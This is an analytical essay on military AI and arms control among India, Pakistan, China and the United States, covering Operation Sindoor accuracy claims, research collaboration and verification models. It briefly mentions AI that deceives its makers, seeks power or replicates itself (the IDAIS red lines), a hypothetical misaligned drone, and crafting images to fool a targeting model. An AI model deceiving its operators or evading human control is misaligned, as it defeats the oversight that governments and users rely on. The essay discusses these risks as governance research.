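On 7 May 2025 India began Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites that its Press Information Bureau described as terrorist camps. Pakistan retaliated with drones, and the fighting lasted until 10 May. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, but it was only the second time that one nuclear state had used air power on another's territory.

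That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the operation, told reporters that the army had used around 23 applications to build a shared picture of the battle. AI combined data from many sensors and summarised what had happened in the previous three hours. Weather forecasts helped the artillery fire accurately at long range. One model had been trained on about 26 years of data on Pakistani sensors, including their frequencies, movements and units, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). Sahni said that humans had stayed in the loop throughout.

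The most striking claim concerned accuracy, and the press reported it in three ways. One account came from ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* and another from The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*:

| Account | Figure | What was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rediff | "over 90 per cent" | Tracking enemy sensors and the units that had them |
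| ThePrint | 94% | Predicting where a gun or missile unit would be |
| The Tribune, headline | 94% | Hitting Pakistani targets |

These are different achievements, since an army could know exactly where a gun was and miss it, or hit the right place after the gun had left.

Even if reported correctly, the 94% figure can mean several things. Suppose a system examines 1,000 possible launch sites, of which 100 contain a missile launcher, and judges 94% of each kind correctly. It finds 94 launchers but also marks 54 of the 900 empty sites for attack, so more than a third of the sites it marks are empty. If 94% instead means the share of marked sites that contain a launcher, only 6% of them are empty. It is unclear from Sahni's published remarks which measure the army used, or whether it tested the model on old data or on the fighting itself.

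A proper check would compare the Indian system's predictions with Pakistan's record of where its guns and launchers were, but neither country has an obvious reason to share its data. Satellite photographs can show a crater, but not whether an algorithm or an officer chose the target. False evidence also makes checking harder. A year after the fighting, the Indian government was still rebutting fabricated videos of it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

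Later analysts have added little. An April 2026 article in South Asian Voices discusses the 94% figure at length, but attributes it to an Indian officer. Joshi thinks the operation did much to validate the army's plans. That may be right, but Joshi's description of the AI tools also comes from Sahni. These articles repeat one general's briefing and don't independently confirm it.

In December 2022 Chinese troops tried to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border. According to Joshi, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the command responsible for India's nuclear forces, said at the Delhi summit that the army had used AI to predict and counter the Chinese moves. Observers had assumed that the United States warned India beforehand. Both explanations could be true, but the difference matters to a Chinese planner, because India would still have its own software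 next time even if the United States gave no warning.

### India's channels with other governments

India and the United States agreed in 2022 to start a dialogue on AI in defence. In February 2025 President Trump and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced an alliance between American and Indian makers of autonomous systems, and welcomed a partnership between Anduril and India's Mahindra Group. Such cooperation should help the two governments understand each other's equipment. It may also make India's abilities harder for China to assess, since Chinese analysts have to work out which of them depend on American help.

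It is hard to find any record of official talks devoted to military AI between India and either China or Pakistan, though they may have held some in private. India and Pakistan have a military hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025, and India and China have hotlines between commanders on the border. Officers could use these hotlines to discuss a stray drone as easily as a stray patrol, but those at each end would need to know what the drone could do by itself and whether their own side had ordered its flight. South Asian Voices proposes that India and Pakistan use existing hotlines to clarify such incidents quickly and agree on which targets are especially sensitive, which suggests that they have not yet done so.

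The February 2026 summit in Delhi could have brought some of these governments together, but the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration covers subjects such as skills, energy efficiency and access to computing, and does not mention military use. The published list of 87 endorsing countries includes India, China and the United States, but not Pakistan. China was "all but absent" from the event, according to TIME.

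Military AI was prominent elsewhere at the summit. The army exhibited a facial recognition system and software for mapping a battlefield. Shinghal called for international rules on autonomous weapons, and Rana's speech discussed China's focus on such weapons, according to Business Today's *From Maven To Gospel, AI Shifts The Frontiers Of War And Peace* (2026). Foreign governments could learn something from these speeches but did not have to respond.

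### China, India and Pakistan

Grantland and colleagues write that Indian planners see AI as a way to manage rivalry with China and Pakistan at the same time. The two rivalries are hard to separate. Sahni said that China had given Pakistan "both overt and covert support" during the 2025 fighting and expected this to continue. India recovered pieces of Chinese PL-15 missiles and said it had jammed Chinese-supplied air defences, according to the Press Information Bureau. Indian engineers may have learned something about Chinese hardware from the debris, but they would learn less from it about any software Pakistan has received or might receive.

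Pakistan is also developing military AI. Its air force has a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, which works on automatic threat recognition and electronic warfare. South Asian Voices (2026) says the centre has raised concern in India about how closely Chinese and Pakistani systems might fit together. The centre's founding date is uncertain, since this article gives 2020 and the April one gives 2022. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise centred on AI-enabled operations, but Pakistan has published less than India about how it uses AI in practice.

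India cannot easily reassure Pakistan while preparing for a stronger China. Sahni said that the army's AI tools were not directed at any particular country and would be available "along all our borders". That is sensible for India, because software that finds Chinese guns in the mountains can also help to find Pakistani guns on the plains. But it creates a security dilemma, because Pakistan has to prepare for how India could use the tools, even if it believes what Sahni said about their purpose.

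An understanding between the United States and China would not bind India or Pakistan. Suppose the two powers promised never to deploy a drone that its operator could not recall, and showed each other enough evidence to trust the promise. Unless the promise covered exports, China could still sell such a drone to Pakistan. India would not have seen the evidence, so it might also doubt that the PLA was keeping the promise on the border with India. India could then buy more armed drones, and Pakistan would have to respond.

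An agreement between the larger powers could still help if it led China to build fewer weapons. India would then have less to fear from China and less reason to build weapons that also worry Pakistan. But India would have to know that China was holding back, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 doesn't provide that information, because it is for warnings between those two governments.

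### Whether India's programme is large enough to matter

There is a good case that India's military AI is too small to drive an arms race. The 4 billion rupees a year in the 2019 order was roughly a thousandth of the $54.6 billion that the US Department of Defense requested for a single office in 2026. The two sums cover different years and different things, but better figures would be unlikely to close the gap. Joshi reports that India had around 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, and expected another 20,000, while China had hundreds of thousands and the United States had millions. Joshi also says that slow procurement and rivalry between the services hold India back, and that it is unrealistic for India to compete with China in every area of AI. A Chinese government trying to match the United States would probably build much the same forces even if India had no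 military AI.

This argument is weaker for Pakistan. Pakistan's economy and military budget are much smaller than India's, so an Indian programme that is minor by Chinese standards could still worry it. Pakistan also has fewer other rivals that could explain its choices. Wallace's test for an arms race concerns total military spending, which can be large in India even if AI spending is small. AI could therefore make a larger arms race worse while accounting for little of the spending.

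The usual reply is that even a small programme could cause a border crisis. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted four days. South Asian Voices points out that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look alike to sensors, and that some can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An Indian AI system could run on a few computers, and if it mistook even one nuclear-capable launcher for ordinary artillery, Pakistan might see the strike as an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

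That reply is convincing about war, but it does not show that India's programme will cause an arms race. A country can blunder into a crisis with weapons it bought years earlier, and its rival may not buy more afterwards. There is only weak evidence that the 2025 fighting sped up either country's AI programme. Dutta reported the Indian army's roadmap two months after the ceasefire, and the Pakistani exercise followed seven months later, but both armed forces were working on AI before the fighting.

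Sahni's briefing could have encouraged Pakistan to respond, since it advertised an ability without giving Pakistan a way to judge it. Pakistani officers who believed the 94% accuracy figure would have a reason to want a similar system. A cheaper option is to change how their radars transmit and move their guns more often, since they now know the Indian model relies on 26 years of their signals and movements. India would then have to collect new data, and its old accuracy figure would be out of date.

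## Researchers who share methods but are losing contact

AI researchers in the United States, China and India understand each other's work far better than their governments do. They read the same papers, test their programs on the same public data sets and send their results to the same conferences. One of the most prestigious is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor.

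Engineers in Bengaluru and Beijing can test two vehicle-recognition programs on the same photographs and agree on which makes fewer mistakes. Government officials and military officers have gained little from this shared technical language, partly because they use some of its terms differently from engineers.

### What officials mean by "alignment"

Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals people intended it to have. Chinese researchers have an equivalent word, *duiqi* (对齐). In 2025, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement whose Chinese text calls for both the "alignment" and "human control" of advanced AI.

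Chinese leaders talk more about control. Xi Jinping warned of AI slipping out of control in a Shanghai speech in July 2026, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the researchers' sense. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's top theory journal published an essay that seemed to include preserving human judgment and power in "human control". A tutoring program that does exactly what its makers intended is aligned, but it could still undermine human control in this wider sense if pupils stopped thinking for themselves.

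"Alignment" also appears in the US military's January 2026 memorandum on AI contracts, in which Pete Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. A researcher might take that phrase to cover a model that deceives its operators, while an official in a dispute with Anthropic might have been thinking of a model that refuses a lawful order. India's ETAI framework for trustworthy military AI has no heading for alignment, and the closest is "reliability and robustness".

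Suppose a drone's makers want it to attack radars, but in training it learns to attack anything that transmits a radio signal. A researcher would call the drone misaligned. A Chinese officer could reply that it is under human control because its operator can recall it, and an American official could call the flaw an acceptable risk. All three could be right without having discussed whether the drone would attack an ambulance with a radio.

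"Verification" causes similar trouble. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, it means assessing whether a system works as specified. Diplomats use it to mean checking whether another state is keeping a promise. An engineer who offers to verify a drone may be offering only to test it for its owner.

In these examples, the differences depend more on people's jobs than on their nationalities. An American and a Chinese researcher would probably agree about the drone sooner than either would agree with an officer from their own country. Contact between researchers therefore can't supply a shared military vocabulary unless some of them also talk to officers, as a few do in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

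### Whether they write fewer papers together

Jointly written papers are the easiest form of contact to count. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. It compares the number of papers each pair of countries wrote together with the number expected by chance, given how much each country collaborates overall. Raw numbers can mislead because countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with everyone. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and about 5% of Italy's.

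By this measure, the United States and China grew apart between 2000 and 2021. Their researchers wrote more papers together, but the number fell further and further below what would be expected from the two countries' output. India's tie with the United States also weakened, although the two countries still collaborated more than expected in 2017–2021. Over the same period, India moved closer to China, despite their border dispute. The data end before India and the United States agreed in 2022 to start a dialogue on AI in defence, so they cannot show whether the dialogue brought the two countries' researchers closer again.

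More recent figures for the United States and China suggest the same trend. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and described the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that the partnership had peaked in 2019. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also finds a turning point in 2019 for research on critical technologies in general. But ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, found in an undated analysis that joint AI papers were still increasing, by 3%.

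The number of joint US-Chinese papers can rise while their share of Chinese research falls. China published under 5% of the world's AI papers in 2000 and nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Suppose Chinese researchers write 100 papers, 10 of them with Americans, and a few years later write 300, 15 of them with Americans. The number of joint papers has grown by half, but their share has dropped from 10% to 5%. A falling share means that a growing part of Chinese research involves no Americans, but it doesn't prove that any particular researchers have lost touch.

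The decline may be sharpest in machine learning, which supplies the methods for most modern AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. In 2020–2024, work between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration, more than any other pair of countries. In machine learning, the share was about 8%, and only 5% of all pairs of co-authors were in different countries. Li and colleagues suspect that political tension is the cause, but their data cannot rule out other causes.

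The small field of AI governance research may be an exception. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint research in this field has intensified under the second Trump administration, even as cooperation on policy has broken down. Governance researchers are also among the most likely to talk to officials.

Co-authorship is also a poor measure of who has worked in whose laboratories. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Few Americans therefore have the first-hand knowledge of Chinese laboratories that many Chinese scientists have of American ones.

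### Restrictions on both sides

The United States and China signed their main agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979. In December 2024 they extended it for five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The agreement covers work between government agencies, so professors in the two countries can still write AI papers together.

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that could directly affect those professors. It would bar researchers from spending federal grants on any collaboration with countries OMB considers adversaries, unless a law or a political appointee allows it. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science objected that one Chinese member could force American grant holders to leave a large international project (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*).

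Congress has blocked the rule only until 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists. The National Science Foundation has dropped provisions that it based solely on OMB's proposal, but other agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. A similar appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would renew the block.

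American visa policy is also unsettled. A Trump administration rule would have admitted most foreign students and exchange visitors for at most four years, less time than many doctorates take. A federal judge struck it down in November (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

A mistake over sanctions quickly damaged trust in March 2026. On 23 March the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to ban anyone from an institution under US sanctions, including several Chinese AI companies. They had linked to a government search tool that covered far more institutions than intended, according to The Transmitter (2026). Four days later they apologised and said they had meant to exclude only those on a list of terrorist groups and drug traffickers.

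By then the China Association for Science and Technology had accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported. The association withdrew travel funding for the conference and refused to count its 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. It still refused to count them after the apology. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The two sides eventually agreed about what the rule meant, but this did not end the boycott.

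China also limits contact by restricting foreign access to its research. In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, stopped many foreign subscribers from reading dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, and it is unclear how much of that access it has since restored. The loss also affects people who study China's armed forces, because a dissertation can explain in detail a method that a PLA purchase notice only names.

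Chinese authorities had reportedly already advised AI experts not to visit the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking some of them to hand over their passports.

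Companies have also become less open for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training data. Researchers in all three countries can still read the same papers, but those papers no longer describe some of the most important systems.

### What scientists' own meetings have achieved

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known attempt by scientists to keep talking. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and helped to prepare several treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped to organise the Venice meeting. Each of the first four meetings ended with a joint statement:

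| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, and research on checking the claims of developers and states |
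| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to support them, and AI designed to be safe from the start |

The signatories were senior enough for governments to notice. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell signed all four statements. Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the last three. Some signatories worked for AI companies, including Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu and ByteDance in China. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials.

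The statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly specific dangers, in both languages, but it is harder to name a government decision that resulted from them. They also add little to the discussion of military AI, because they treat weapons as something criminals or terrorists might build with AI's help and do not propose limits on how armed forces use AI. A government could accept every red line in the Beijing statement and still deploy the radar-hunting munition. Leaving out military use probably made it easier for the Chinese participants to sign, but it is also the main way the statements differ from Pugwash.

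No signatory listed an affiliation with an Indian institution. Indian experts have had a larger role in the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs (Bengio, 2026). India and China both nominated members of its advisory panel, so experts from both countries commented on the same text. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

### What the restrictions protect and what they cost

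Governments have serious security reasons to limit contact. An American who helps a Chinese colleague recognise vehicles in fog may also be helping a drone to find tanks. Tsinghua publishes at NeurIPS and also sells AI to the PLA. Anyone can read a finished paper, but people who work together also learn which approaches failed and how to fix the ones that almost worked. China can defend its travel limits in the same way, since an engineer who knows DeepSeek's unpublished methods might reveal them abroad or take a job there.

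A rule that stops only the dangerous work is difficult to write. One bill in Congress would bar federal grant holders from working with institutions on US restricted lists, but few of the PLA's AI suppliers in CSET's 2021 study were on such lists. OMB's broader rule would cover the other suppliers, but it would also cover Chinese mathematicians who have nothing to do with the PLA. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

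Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the restrictions do. OMB conceded that it could not estimate the cost of its rule, according to AIBS. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, an older study by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, suggests that some good science would be lost, though the best researchers may also be the most likely to find foreign partners. People also avoid contact that is still legal. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, and a professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

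The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that cutting ties would make it harder for the United States to compare its own science with China's. For military AI, this loss is real but limited. A visiting professor can learn how good a Chinese laboratory is, but is unlikely to learn what the PLA plans to do with the laboratory's work. Models of technology races also suggest that knowing more about who is ahead can sometimes make a race more dangerous.

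Such knowledge is most useful when a government overestimates its rival, as the United States did during the missile gap. If a Chinese university announces a breakthrough in drone swarms, an American scientist who has worked with the team may be able to tell the Department of Defense that the method is five years old and fails in rain.

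## What rivals could show each other without giving away secrets

A government that wants a rival to understand its military AI could invite the rival to inspect it. Governments rarely do this with any weapon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) suggests this is because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to weaken the state that allowed it.

Their argument bears on the claim that ignorance drives arms races. They point out that a state can prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access to its territory. Two rivals stay ignorant of each other's weapons largely because at least one of them thinks the knowledge is too dangerous to share.

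### How an inspection can reveal too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build a new weapon and another wants to prevent it. The second state can arm in response or attack, either of which would hurt both states, or offer concessions in return for restraint. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough that the first state would not gain by cheating. It must also not reveal so much that the second state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

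The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state that could arm will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding a build-up, which the rival can offer as a reward. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. (The model assumes that the rival always learns of a finished weapon, because the owner wants to show it off.)

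Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to notice only a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, they need to notice 87.5%. A state that can safely accept inspections that would reveal at most half of all attempts could make a deal in the first case but not the second. Military AI may be closer to the second case, because an armed force can adapt civilian software quickly.

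According to Coe and Vaynman, the obstacle to an arms control deal between two rival states is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. If they could learn only that, monitoring could be as close to perfect as necessary, neither state would have to trust the other, and the two could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

Their clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. But the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A full inspection would have shown that Iraq had no such weapons, but it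 would also have exposed Saddam's security arrangements.

Coe and Vaynman believe that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if inspections could have been done without the risk of exposing other Iraqi secrets. This is uncertain, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to attack. Still, the case shows the danger of treating secrecy as proof of a hidden weapon, a mistake that American analysts of the PLA could also make.

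A state may also want to keep a weakness secret. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections of their forces because inspectors would have discovered the "bareness of the cupboard". They wanted to hide this from France as well as from potential enemies, because Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany and lacked the forces to do so. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships in the 1920s, and those treaties did not need inspectors because spies could see such large ships being built.

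American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in the 1980s, when they discussed a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators later settled on more limited access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had resisted inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

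### Counting drones, reading test rules and copying a model

The same trade-off looks different for each thing that a government might disclose about a drone and its software:

| What the rival sees | What it learns | What it still does not know | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones at their bases | How many there are | Whether the software picks targets | Where to attack them |
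| The test procedures | How the owner says it checks its drones | Whether it follows the procedures | Some help with testing weapons |
| The model's weights | How the model responds to any picture | Whether the drones in the field use the same weights | The model itself and ways to fool it |

Sharing a model's weights is the worst option because it exposes the model without showing that the owner will keep using it. A rival with a copy could test millions of altered pictures to find a paint pattern that would hide its radars from the model, or it could install the model in its own drones. The owner could load different weights the next morning. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access will always expose cheating, but with software, that much access may require inspectors to watch the drones continuously.

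An equivalent of the missile factory's sensor might work better. The rival could submit pictures of ambulances, warships and radars, and the owner could run them through the drone's software in a sealed room and reveal only whether the drone would have attacked. Each answer would give away a little about the software, so the owner would have to limit the number of pictures. The rival would also have to trust that the deployed drones ran the same software.

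Test procedures reveal the least information that an enemy could use. They also give some idea of how careful their owner intends to be. They cannot prove that a government is keeping a promise, so they could support a voluntary exchange but not a treaty that depends on detecting violations.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they looked at two more specific properties: how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The second matters because an inspector of a widely used technology will see many unrelated secrets.

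| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for arms control | Warships and aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: a "dead zone" |

Nuclear plants show why both properties matter. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft by inspecting it. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that the West Germans were not building a bomb.

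Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. States reached almost no agreements on technologies in the dead zone. The exception is the treaty banning biological weapons, which had serious problems with verification. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Reagan administration feared that inspections would disclose too much about its other space systems.

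A technology that is hard to limit by agreement can become easier to limit. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and for space exploration. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Coe and Vaynman attribute the arms agreement of 1972 to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles that had become easier to recognise. Both changes probably helped. The second explanation is more encouraging for AI, because satellites cannot observe software, but governments could build their autonomous drones with a distinctive shape.

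Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This prediction goes beyond their evidence, since they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI was not one of their 24 cases. But their reasoning applies well to AI, since military AI software resembles civilian software and is built into other systems.

One proposal is to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A government may never know what is inside a rival's drone, but it can see whether the drone crosses a border. The drawback is that the government can react only after the drone has crossed.

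### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach to their warships. In the 1960s the two navies followed each other closely, and captains sometimes steered at rival ships or pointed weapons at them. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with two Soviet warships within two days. A captain who saw a ship turn towards him had little time to decide whether it was harassing him or attacking.

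The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Ships used agreed signals to announce manoeuvres and warn that submarines were exercising nearby. The governments also gave a few days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping, and officers from both navies met every year to review how the rules were working.

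None of this required either navy to reveal what its ships could do. A captain could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship without knowing the gun's range. The yearly reviews also let officers complain about a dangerous manoeuvre without starting a public quarrel between governments.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), write of the agreement's "perceived success" in making accidental escalation less likely. "Perceived" is sensible because the two countries were also on better terms in the early 1970s, which might have made their captains more careful anyway. But the navies continued their reviews after relations worsened at the end of the decade, so both presumably found them useful.

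### Rules for machines that meet at sea

Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous boat will follow its programming even when the situation has changed. Its owner may be out of radio contact and unable to recall it. If the boat then fires, the other side has to guess whether a government ordered the attack.

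Their agreement would set rules for how such systems behave when they meet. Governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, discuss problems between their armed forces, and set up a hotline for incidents. Like the 1972 rules, the new rules would apply to conduct that outsiders can see, so a rival could tell whether a boat kept its distance without reading its code.

Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are those that nobody gains by breaking. For example, a government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If its rival made the same announcement, ships from the two sides could meet without either starting a fight. This depends on the ships recognising an attack correctly. A ship that mistook a signal flare for a missile would fire at a ship that had not fired.

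Rules are likely to fail when obeying them is dangerous. Under older laws of naval warfare, submarines had to surface before attacking merchant ships, which left them exposed. In the First World War, this gave their commanders a strong reason to ignore the rules. In a war, the owner of an autonomous drone that was required to slow down and identify itself might have the same reason to ignore that requirement. An agreement of this kind is therefore more suitable for preventing a war than for limiting how it is fought.

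Horowitz and Scharre also consider the drawbacks of several other measures:

| Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Describe how an armed force tests its AI | A rival may learn to build more reliable weapons |
| Mark drones with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are | Owners can lie, and observers can misunderstand the marks |
| Keep autonomous systems out of certain disputed areas | A government may fear that staying away weakens its claim |
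| Share civilian research on AI safety | A rival's armed forces may use the results |
| Require human control over every nuclear launch | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation |

The first drawback is hard to weigh because a government may prefer that its rival's drones work badly in a war, but it also has to fly near those drones in peacetime. Horowitz and Scharre do not say whether reliable drones in war or unreliable ones in peacetime are the greater danger. The answer probably depends on how likely war is and how often the two sides' machines meet in peacetime.

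A state that wanted automatic nuclear retaliation could sign a promise to keep humans in charge and then break it. The risk is limited because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge. The promise would therefore change little about how nuclear forces work, though it might reassure a rival that had feared automatic retaliation.

### What AI laboratories could share

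Governments can't arrange all of this by themselves, because private companies develop the most capable models. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on measures that companies as well as governments could adopt. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the results:

- crisis hotlines;
- sharing reports of incidents;
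- system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests;
- watermarks and other ways of showing where a picture or recording came from;
- joint exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave or act out a crisis;
- sharing data sets and tests.

Shoker and colleagues argue that laboratories can cooperate on safety without giving away what makes their models powerful, because safety research is a separate field from research on making models more powerful. For example, a company might publish a test of whether a chatbot helps people build bombs without revealing how it trained the chatbot. They also note that voluntary measures can start small and change as models improve, and that the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out most general-purpose AI because it is not obviously a weapon.

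Safety and performance are harder to separate in weapons. A drone that always recognises an ambulance is safer, but also better at finding the tank beside the ambulance. Companies may therefore be more willing to share chatbot research than arms makers are to share research on target recognition.

As of 2026, some of these measures are common practice. The leading American laboratories usually publish system cards with their main models. American and Chinese experts act out crises in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but they don't run the actual systems of a laboratory or an army. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. It is less clear that American and Chinese laboratories have any crisis line between them.

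A foreign military can learn little about military AI even from system cards. A public model's card may describe how the model refuses to help with weapons, while the version the company supplies to the US Department of Defense behaves differently. A Chinese officer could read every published card and still not know what the department's models refuse to do.

### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

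Colin Kahl, who leads the dialogue's American team, suggested a longer list of measures in his reply to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by Sisson, another member of the dialogue. The United States and China would share their principles and procedures for testing military AI, "not code". They would give notice of exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share what they had learned about safety. A human would have to approve any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft met in peacetime. They would also agree on ways to check that a voice or message on an official line was genuine, because AI can now imitate both.

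Sun Chenghao, replying from the Chinese side, also wanted notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. But Sun warned that a claim of human control may mean little, since the person in charge often has only a symbolic role and little chance to intervene. A state could easily announce a peacetime rule that a human must approve each shot, but the other side would struggle to check whether it was being followed.

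The participants disagreed more about where to begin. Kahl favoured steps that neither side would regret, even while they remained rivals. Xiao Qian called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, but military AI is hard to monitor, so Xiao has a reasonable point. Still, small exchanges might be one of the few ways to build that trust.

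AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises proposals that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. The proposals are mainly about cyberattacks, in which one side's automated defence might block suspicious activity and the other side's software might treat that response as an attack.

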